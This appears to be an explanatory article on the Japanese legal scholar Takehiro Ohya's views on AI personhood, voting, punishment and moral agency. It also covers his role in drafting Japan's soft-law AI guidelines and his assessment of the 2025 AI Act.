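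Ohya used the distinction between instrumental and essential personhood to sort two well-known proposals. In a draft of May 2016, a committee of the European Parliament suggested making some robots "electronic persons". Ohya counted this proposal as instrumental because the committee's immediate concerns were taxation and compensation for damage by robots that act on their own, though the draft also raised the questions of what robots are by nature and whether they might one day need their own legal category. Ugo Pagallo, who writes on the law of robots, had discussed giving robots a limited power to act in law, like that of slaves in ancient Rome. Ohya classed this as an argument about essential personhood because it relied on the claim that a robot is something between an animal and a human being.

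The classification depends on the reason given for a legal status, and the same status could be justified by either kind of reason. Roman owners found it convenient to let slaves do business for them, so somebody could defend Pagallo's model on purely practical grounds. Nakagawa (2025), in *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*, summarises a practical argument by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. If an AI agent learns something while working for a client, the law needs a way to decide whether the client knows it too. Chopra and White thought it a mistake to avoid this issue by refusing AI any legal standing.

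In Ohya's view, lawmakers could give instrumental personhood even to the AI of 2024 if it were convenient, much as they give it to an estate. Essential personhood becomes an issue with AGI, which might have some or all of the properties on which people base their own claim to rights. It is harder to say which properties those are. A test based on reason or language excludes some humans, such as patients in a persistent vegetative state, while one based on the capacity to suffer includes many animals. Ohya argued in 2017 that AI reverses this pattern, because it can reason and use language better than some humans but cannot suffer.

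The American philosopher David Gunkel rejects the choice between person and thing that these arguments assume. In *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a Robot a Person, a Thing or Something Else?"), a review of Gunkel's book *Person, Thing, Robot*, Shimizu (2025) describes how Gunkel questions this division and starts from people's relations with robots. Ohya's two kinds of personhood give different reasons for classifying AI as a person instead of a thing, but both keep the division.

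### Counting an AGI

Ohya then asked how many persons there would be if an AGI did qualify for essential personhood. He had also discussed this problem in a chapter of *AI ga tsunageru shakai* (*The Society That AI Connects*, 2017). In his 2014 book, he had considered whether humans could share a society with beings that are not divided into individuals.

Humans are separate individuals because they cannot directly feel what others feel. A woman who stubs her toe feels the pain, while her husband has to infer it from her shout and her red toe. Networked machines may have no such barrier. Ohya again uses the example of a car's navigation system, which also sends back the car's speed and whether its wipers are on. If such systems drove the cars, and one program chose every route to suit the traffic as a whole, each dashboard unit might be only a terminal of a single large individual.

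He thought voting showed why this matters. Imagined figures illustrate the problem: a town has 100 human voters and one AGI that works through 150 terminals. If the AGI counts as one person, it has 1 vote out of 101 and almost no say. If every terminal has a vote, it has 150 out of 250, or 60 per cent, and wins every election because the terminals always agree. Ohya asked whether anything in between was possible. The town could give the AGI, say, 25 votes. Humans who preferred a candidate by 60 to 40 would then lose by 65 to 60 if the AGI backed the other one, and it would decide every election in which the humans were fewer than 25 votes apart. There is also no good reason to choose 25, because the principle of one person, one vote can't be used to set the number until somebody has decided how many persons there are.

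This problem depends on how the machines are built. If engineers gave each machine a private memory and let it communicate only in words, two machines might come to disagree and vote differently. But someone who owned a machine that voted the way they wanted could make a thousand copies of it before the next election, which no human party can do with its supporters.

Ohya accepts that the trouble may lie partly in modern law, which starts from the individual. Communitarians such as Michael Sandel argue that people are born into a particular society and inherit its values, so they too are parts of a network. Ohya notes that communitarians usually avoid calling the individual inessential because they fear seeming to ignore freedom, and that Sandel thinks people can criticise and revise what they inherit. Feminists who follow Carol Gilligan's ethics of care add that everybody depends on others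 at the beginning and end of life, and that the independent individual is only an assumption. Some consumer lawyers in Japan have started to think similarly. They used to treat children and the elderly as exceptions who needed protection, but now ask whether anyone can be led into a hasty purchase under the right conditions.

These replies suggest that humans are more connected than the law assumes, but they don't help the town count its votes. A woman who shares her village's values still feels pain only in her own body. Care ethics may even make humans and AGI seem more different, because a machine that cannot be hurt doesn't need care as a baby does.

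### Punishing something that cannot die

The other problem Ohya raises is vulnerability (可傷性), the capacity to be hurt and to die, which he had discussed in a chapter of *AI de kawaru hō to shakai* (*Law and Society Changed by AI*, 2020). Criminal law forbids injuring people because they can be injured. It enforces the ban by taking away some or all of the offender's freedom for part of a limited life. Jeremy Bentham described punishment as artificial pain, which the state inflicts to prevent the pain of crime. An AGI would not die unless somebody built it to, so ten years in prison would not be a comparable loss. Ohya wrote in 2024 that lawmakers would need to settle on a sanction for AGI before it gained human rights.

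In his 2016 memo, Ohya wondered whether the law on harm by AI could rely mainly on fines, because criminal law had already changed in two ways. It had partly shifted from retribution, which blames a free person for a choice, towards prevention, which manages the risk of further harm. It had also begun to treat corporations as able to commit crimes themselves, whereas earlier they had only answered for the crimes of their staff.

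Andō has gone much further in this direction. In their 2017 book, he bases punishment on the offender's dangerous disposition, which he compares to the fragility of a glass that never breaks. His theory therefore doesn't need to settle whether anyone has free will. Ohya replied that it would also allow the state to punish people before they did anything, and that the Soviet Union had tried such a theory with severe side effects. His objection is strong for humans but much weaker for today's machines, since nobody thinks it unjust to recall a car with faulty brakes before it crashes. Such a measure may not count as punishment, however. In *人工知能の罪* ("The Crimes of Artificial Intelligence"), Hideaki Satō describes the idea that destroying an AI or erasing its program could prevent crime, and the objection that a purely preventive measure is not a punishment because it expresses no blame.

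The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum had answered the point about pain in 1992. As Nakagawa reports, Solum observed that criminal law punishes corporations even though they have no concept of suffering either. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because when a company is fined, its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A fine might deter an AGI without owners, but only if it had a goal that money could help it achieve. Even then, a grieving family would probably not feel that the AGI had been punished for what it did.

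### Why AI cannot be evil

If a driver runs down three pedestrians to save himself, people blame him and may call him evil. If a self-driving car does the same to protect its passenger, they can call the car badly made, but any moral complaint goes to the manufacturer. In *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, Ohya (2023) concluded from cases like this that AI cannot be evil. Only a being that chooses in response to moral principles can be good or evil, and in his view the AI of June 2023 lacked the mind or consciousness to do so.

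Ohya thought this caused a problem. People often judge what they hear by asking what the speaker wants. A court tends to believe a voluntary confession but checks a denial more carefully, because lies usually favour the liar. People also use intent to interpret questions. A stranger in a ramen shop who asks what "negligence" means probably wants a definition, while a student who hears the same question from a professor of criminal law suspects a trap. None of this works on a chatbot, which gains nothing from a false answer. When asked who Takehiro Ohya was, one chatbot wrongly replied that he was a professional wrestler active in the United States in the 1980s.

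Ohya could recognise that mistake because he knew the answer, but most people ask about things they don't know, or have a machine translate a language they can't read. He compared using generative AI to entering a treasure house with landmines buried in it at a certain rate.

For the same reason, Ohya calls AI "althuman", a different sort of being from us, and not "superhuman". Philosophers have traditionally ranked animals below humans on a single scale, and Nick Bostrom's superintelligence would rank above humans on it. Ohya places AI outside that scale. Dogs that have done something forbidden hide the evidence or look away as if they felt guilty, so in this respect they are closer to us than a program that passes the American bar exam.

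His point about motives is persuasive for chatbots that simply get things wrong. But people also trust thermometers, which have no intentions, because somebody has tested them. Users could judge an AI by its record on questions with known answers if its mistakes followed a pattern. In 2023, however, Ohya thought users could not yet predict when it would fail. When an AI has been trained to please its users, they also have something like a motive to watch for, and can be more suspicious when it agrees with them. Ohya's remedy was to require labels and records that let people tell AI output from human work, trace how it was produced and, if necessary, exclude it.

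Solum's 1992 article contains a more basic challenge. Critics said that AI must lack something a person needs, such as consciousness, intention or free will. According to Nakagawa, Solum answered that this objection would fail if an AI behaved as though it had these things and nobody could give a concrete reason to deny that it did. The same argument applies to Ohya's evidence about dogs, because he infers their guilt from how they behave, and a chatbot can apologise very convincingly. He could reply that dogs share our biology, whereas a chatbot has learned to apologise from human writing. That is a fair reason to treat the two differently, but it depends on how each came to behave as it does, and a future AGI might learn differently.

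### The 2024–2028 project

Since April 2024 Ohya has been working on these questions in a four-year project, described in KAKEN's *Development of AI Technology and Transformation of Person* (2024). The project starts with ordinary decisions that people make with AI's help. Ohya argues that people can no longer make meaningful decisions without this help, which raises the worry that others will manipulate them and the question of who is responsible for the results. He thinks a model that bases responsibility on self-determination cannot answer that question, and he proposes to develop two other models.

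In one, people organise and respond as groups. The project summary gives no example, but a trade union that negotiates over the software that assigns its members' shifts seems to fit. A union could hire an expert to find out how the software ranks workers, which no single worker could do, and it could threaten a strike. The closest result so far is probably a 2025 conference talk by Ohya and Taiki Todo on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct staff. KAKEN's list of Ohya's work also includes several items from 2024 under the project, among them the AGI paper, a talk on legal personhood and an article, "Credit, Trust, Entrustment", which sorts out concepts of responsibility and explanation. As of May 2026, the list had nothing from 2026.

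The other model treats a person and her AI as a single unit. This has some appeal for a victim, who would not need to find out whether the human or the software made the mistake. The Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi also doubts that people act alone. Deguchi (2024), in *人 〈わたし〉 と人格をもったAI 〈e-ひと〉 が共生する 〈WE社会〉 へ* ("Towards a 'WE Society' of Humans and AI with Personhood"), argues that even riding a bicycle takes the bicycle, the road, the people who maintain it and enough oxygen in the air. However, he imagines AI with its own personhood living alongside humans, and in a lecture on "human unemployment" he calls the right relationship between them fellowship. An AI can carry part of the blame as a fellow, but not if it counts as part of its user.

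Ohya's single unit of user and AI would also include a part that someone else controls, the AI. If a company updated an AI assistant overnight and it made a ruinous investment the next morning, the user would be held responsible as if she had changed her own mind. In 2016 Ohya asked what use a self-driving car would be if its driver always took the blame, and the same question applies to AI assistants.

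## What part has Ohya played in Japan's AI rules, and what does he think of guidelines without penalties?

Ohya has contributed to Japanese government panels on AI since 2016, and none of the guidelines they produced carries a penalty. Lawyers call such guidelines soft law, as opposed to hard law, which a parliament enacts and the state can enforce. In his 2024 interview with Suzuki, Ohya said a company that breaks a guideline risks little more than public disapproval.

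Ohya's work on Japan's AI rules began at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, where he gave a panel his memo on responsibility and legal personhood in February 2016. He later joined the panel's successor, the AI Network Society Conference. An early member list also includes executives from NTT Data, NEC and IBM, the secretary-general of the consumer group Shufuren, and many academics. The ministry issued guidelines for developing AI in July 2017 and for using it in August 2019, according to a timeline in Iino (2024), *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* ("On the AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0"). The member lists show that Ohya belonged to the conference, but not what he argued there or whether he changed either text.

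### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

More is known about his part in a Cabinet Office council that drafted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2018. About twenty people sat on it, from companies such as Toyota and Hitachi, universities, the Japan Medical Association and a group concerned with technology for older people. Their draft of November 2018 started from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then set out seven principles, addressed mainly to governments and legislators:

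- AI must not infringe basic human rights, and people should make their own judgments about what it proposes.
- Everyone should have an equal chance to learn how to use AI and what its limits are.
- Organisations should take special care with data on people's behaviour, because AI can infer their politics or finances from it.
- Society should protect the systems that AI controls against attack.
- No country or company should use its hold on data to compete unfairly.
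- People should be safe from unjust discrimination and get as much explanation as possible of how AI systems work.
- Governments should remove rules that obstruct the use of AI, and let data cross borders where privacy and security allow.

The government adopted the final principles on 29 March 2019. Ohya says in *Ethics for the Unclear and Unpresent Danger*, Keio University's short introduction to his research, that he advocates the principles.

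At the October 2018 meeting, he commented on an earlier draft that made happiness the basic aim. He pointed out that well-being and self-fulfilment can conflict, as when a scholar gives up sleep to write a paper. He suggested guaranteeing everyone a minimum of well-being and letting them live in their own way beyond that. The draft also gave people control over their personal data, but Ohya thought the real danger was that somebody might use the data to make unfair decisions about a person's life, for example by refusing to pay for medical care because the patient would be dead in three years. The November draft included a principle against unjust discrimination, though this can't be credited to Ohya alone because the law professor Susumu Hirano had also asked for one.

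He also told the council that rules discourage companies most when they are unclear. He wanted clear lines of responsibility and as many explicit bans as possible, with the details left to each sector. Where nobody could say who was responsible for a loss, compulsory insurance could pay the victim without anyone having to divide the blame exactly.

In November the members argued about what it means for a human to decide. The computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa said that only people who understand AI well can judge its advice. Ohya largely agreed, saying that a specialist who checks an AI's reading of an X-ray is making a judgment, while a layperson may just accept it because it looks about right. But he thought the layperson should still take responsibility for the choice, because an AI can't.

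Hiroaki Kitano, the deputy chair, raised the harder case of a self-driving car, which would be dangerous if its passenger had to approve every turn. He added that people adopt AI largely because it often decides better than they do, so insisting on human judgment to protect human dignity might cause accidents. Ohya answered that the law could make the AI a legal person, but this would achieve nothing unless the AI had assets to pay with. Otherwise, the law would have to count the choice to use a system as a human decision. The passenger chose to ride and the maker or operator chose to offer the car, so they could share the responsibility.

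This solves Kitano's problem, but it makes human decision-making a much weaker safeguard. Shinichi Urakawa, an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan, told the same meeting that his company's staff no longer checked every simple contract or payout, because the software had become more accurate than they were. They checked the algorithm instead. On Ohya's account, people are still responsible because they chose the software. If it wrongly rejects a customer's claim, she can blame them, even though no person considered the claim.

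Ohya also wanted companies to keep the records needed to understand a system even when they couldn't publish them. A log might be enormous or contain trade secrets, but investigators could still ask for it after an accident.

Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks supported Ohya's broader reading of human decision, and suggested that the text refer to "using AI" instead of AI's proposals. The minutes don't show who settled the final wording. Ohya attended in December, but a successor council set up in February 2019 finished the work. He did not attend its meeting on 28 February, but was a member by April 2023.

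Japan's work reached the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, partly through the council's members. Hirano and the chair, Osamu Sudo, belonged to the expert group preparing the OECD's AI principles. The group first met in September 2018, and the OECD adopted its recommendation in May 2019, two months after Japan adopted its own principles. Ohya was not Japan's representative. In 2019 he told Keio University that studies of guidelines in Japan, the EU and the United States would form the basis of harmonisation at the OECD. The EU's plans also influenced Japan, where officials delayed decisions about part of their draft until they knew more about those plans.

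### The guidelines for business

In April 2024 the government replaced the 2017 and 2019 guidelines, and a 2022 text from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), with a single set, the AI Guidelines for Business. The two ministries describe the merger in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) ("Overview of the AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0"). For the new guidelines, they drew on the AI Network Society Conference and a separate METI committee, and took public comments for a month. Ohya belonged to the conference but not to METI's committee.

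The guidelines set out which risks developers, providers and business users of AI should consider, and call for stronger precautions where the risk is greater. In *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* ("Latest Developments in AI Governance Policy"), METI official Nagano (2025) calls them a "living document" meant to support voluntary action. Ohya told Suzuki that the guidelines aimed to balance developers' freedom against individual dignity, and that they covered cases where a human should make the final decision after seeing an AI's output.

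Ohya says he was also involved in the ministry's discussions of AI in public administration. Some local governments, he said, were nervous even about automatic transcription, while others used AI ambitiously without noticing the problems. He expected the first group to stay cautious and the second to go further unless somebody made clear which tasks they could hand over to AI.

Ohya was still a member of the AI Network Society Conference in March 2025 but had left by September. By November 2025 he was deputy chair of the AI Governance Study Group, which works under the conference, and he still held the post in August 2026. He did not sit on the AI Institutional Study Group, whose work led to Japan's AI Act, or on the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy.

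### The case for soft law

Ohya's main argument for this approach is that nobody knows enough about AI to write fixed rules for it. In slides for a talk in June 2022, he compared AI with nuclear power, space and the life sciences, whose problems he called "known unknowns". Scientists broadly understand what can go wrong at a nuclear plant, but the regulator may know less than the companies it supervises. One remedy is to keep the regulator separate from those companies, as Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority does. Ohya sat on the authority's policy evaluation panel from 2019 to 2021, according to Keio University.

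Ohya called AI's problems "unknown unknowns" because even developers are surprised by what their systems become able to do. A regulator who kept away from developers would lose touch with the first people to notice these surprises. He therefore favours a multi-stakeholder process, in which companies, users, engineers, lawyers and officials negotiate the rules and keep revising them as the technology changes.

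In the 2024 interview he added a practical reason, which he presented as Japan's position more than his own. Amending a Japanese statute could easily take ten years, so a law that misjudged the technology would do damage for a long time. If a guideline that most parties find acceptable works well enough, there is no need to legislate. How slowly statutes change may matter more now, because leading forecasts for AGI are earlier than the 2040 or 2050 he mentioned in the interview.

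The nuclear comparison can also be used against him. Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority after the 2011 Fukushima disaster because the previous regulator had been too close to the industry. A multi-stakeholder process deliberately brings regulators and industry together. In November 2025, eleven of the 32 members of Ohya's study group worked for technology or telecoms companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, while two came from groups representing consumers or older users. Ohya's argument that companies know things officials don't is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't explain why they should have so many more seats than the people their products affect.

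It also applies only to risks that are still unknown. People already understand how a lender's software can discriminate, or how a fraudster can use a cloned voice. For these risks, the explicit bans Ohya requested in 2018 seem better, and bans work best if breaking them has consequences.

### American, Chinese and European models

In his 2019 Keio University profile, Ohya described three ways of dealing with information that moves too fast for individuals to process. In the American model, large IT companies look after people's interests. In the Chinese model, the state does so, using technology to steer people for their own good. The European model gives individuals strong legal rights so they can stay in control. He said he was working with AI researchers to find out whether there could be a Japanese model.

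His diagnosis is a particular problem for the European model. If people can't keep up with the information about them, a right to control it may give them little except more forms to agree to. This fits his advice to the Cabinet Office council to worry less about control of data and more about unfair decisions. But the approach he attributed to Japan in 2024 was a way of writing rules, and it doesn't settle whether companies, the state or individuals should make the decisions that people can no longer manage by themselves.

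He was also doubtful about the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans the most dangerous, such as those that manipulate people subliminally, and requires high-risk ones to pass an assessment. Ohya thought the banned cases were easy to recognise but the others would be hard to judge before anything had gone wrong. He mentioned reports that a chatbot had led a user to suicide. The same chatbot might be harmless to most people, so an assessor could rate it as low-risk.

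This is a fair objection to any scheme that relies on one assessment to cover every use of a general-purpose system. It is weaker for software with a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, because an assessor can test for known faults. Assessing a system in advance also doesn't rule out monitoring it afterwards. In Keio University's introduction to his research, Ohya calls for regulations that anticipate future risks. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that governments should prepare to respond to unexpected problems without claiming to know which systems will cause them.

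### Compromise and its costs

Ohya concedes that the multi-stakeholder process has a price. Seen unkindly, he told Suzuki, its results are half-measures. Seen kindly, they are balanced.

The Social Principles are an example of how an important issue can get lost. In November 2018 Noriko Kondo, who represented the group concerned with older people, asked the council to include a message about a peaceful society without war. Kazuto Ataka, an executive at Yahoo Japan, replied that this would only constrain Japan, since other countries would do as they liked. Sudo then said it would be extremely risky to include anything an international meeting could not agree on, and Kitano thought military questions belonged in disarmament talks. Their caution made sense for a text that Japan wanted to take to the G20, but it left military use, one of the most dangerous uses of AI, for others to address.

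Compromise also tends to produce vague wording, because each party can read a vague sentence in its own way. Ohya had told the same council that unclear rules discourage companies. A company may worry less about a vague guideline than about a vague criminal law, since nobody will fine it for guessing wrong. But a vague guideline might still hold back careful companies more than careless ones.

Ohya's other worry was that large American technology companies might ignore the guidelines. Including them on the committee may help, since companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, but it also gives them a chance to resist any rule they would find expensive.

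The process depends on people having time to take part. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* ("Comments on the Draft AI Basic Plan"), the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on its new national AI plan. It asked for about a month, as the 2024 guidelines had, and said it had made a similar complaint about another set of guidelines under the AI Act. The association naturally wants business to have more of a say, but a short deadline is probably even harder on a small consumer group without a legal department.

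### The AI Act of 2025

In 2024 Ohya did not expect Japan to pass a law on AI in the near future, though he thought pressure from the EU might force it to. Japan had already strengthened its data protection rules after the EU adopted strict ones, so that personal data could keep flowing from Europe.

Parliament passed an AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI Legislation"), explains that the debate behind the Act began as the EU adopted binding rules and the United States withdrew its 2023 executive order on AI. Japanese officials and experts wanted a legal basis for the government's guidelines and investigations. These circumstances differ from the pressure Ohya had in mind, because the EU was not threatening to cut Japan off from anything.

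Ohya was wrong about the timing but much closer on the substance. The Act has no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles sets duties for businesses, which must try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, and according to press reports it may publish the names of some companies. Publishing names would be an official version of the public disapproval Ohya described. The minister responsible told parliament that the Act covers foreign companies doing business in Japan, but without penalties this only partly answers Ohya's worry about American firms.

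The Act also avoids his objection that statutes are slow to change, because it leaves most of the content to documents that the government can revise without a new law. In December 2025 the government issued guidelines under the Act that build on the Social Principles. Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, from March 2026, added material on AI agents and on AI in robots and other physical machines. The cabinet approved a second basic plan on 14 July 2026, seven months after the first, and intends to revise it every year for now.

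The plan mostly promotes AI. The Cabinet Office (2026), in *AI政策の現状* ("The Current State of AI Policy"), presents AI as a remedy for labour shortages, noting that the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth in thirty years. But the plan also commits the government to keep reviewing the AI Act. When parliament passed the Act, committees in both houses asked the government to consider binding rules if existing laws and guidelines could not deal with a new risk. Japan's reliance on soft law may therefore be temporary.

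The EU has shown that hard law can change faster than Ohya feared, at least in Europe. In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act came into force, the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But companies had already spent money preparing for the original dates, which is one of the costs Ohya hoped guidelines would avoid.

Japan still has not settled the question Ohya and Kitano discussed in 2018. In April 2026 METI published a guide to civil liability, which distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces the person or that the person relies on. The July plan lists how to divide responsibility for harm as a matter for further study.
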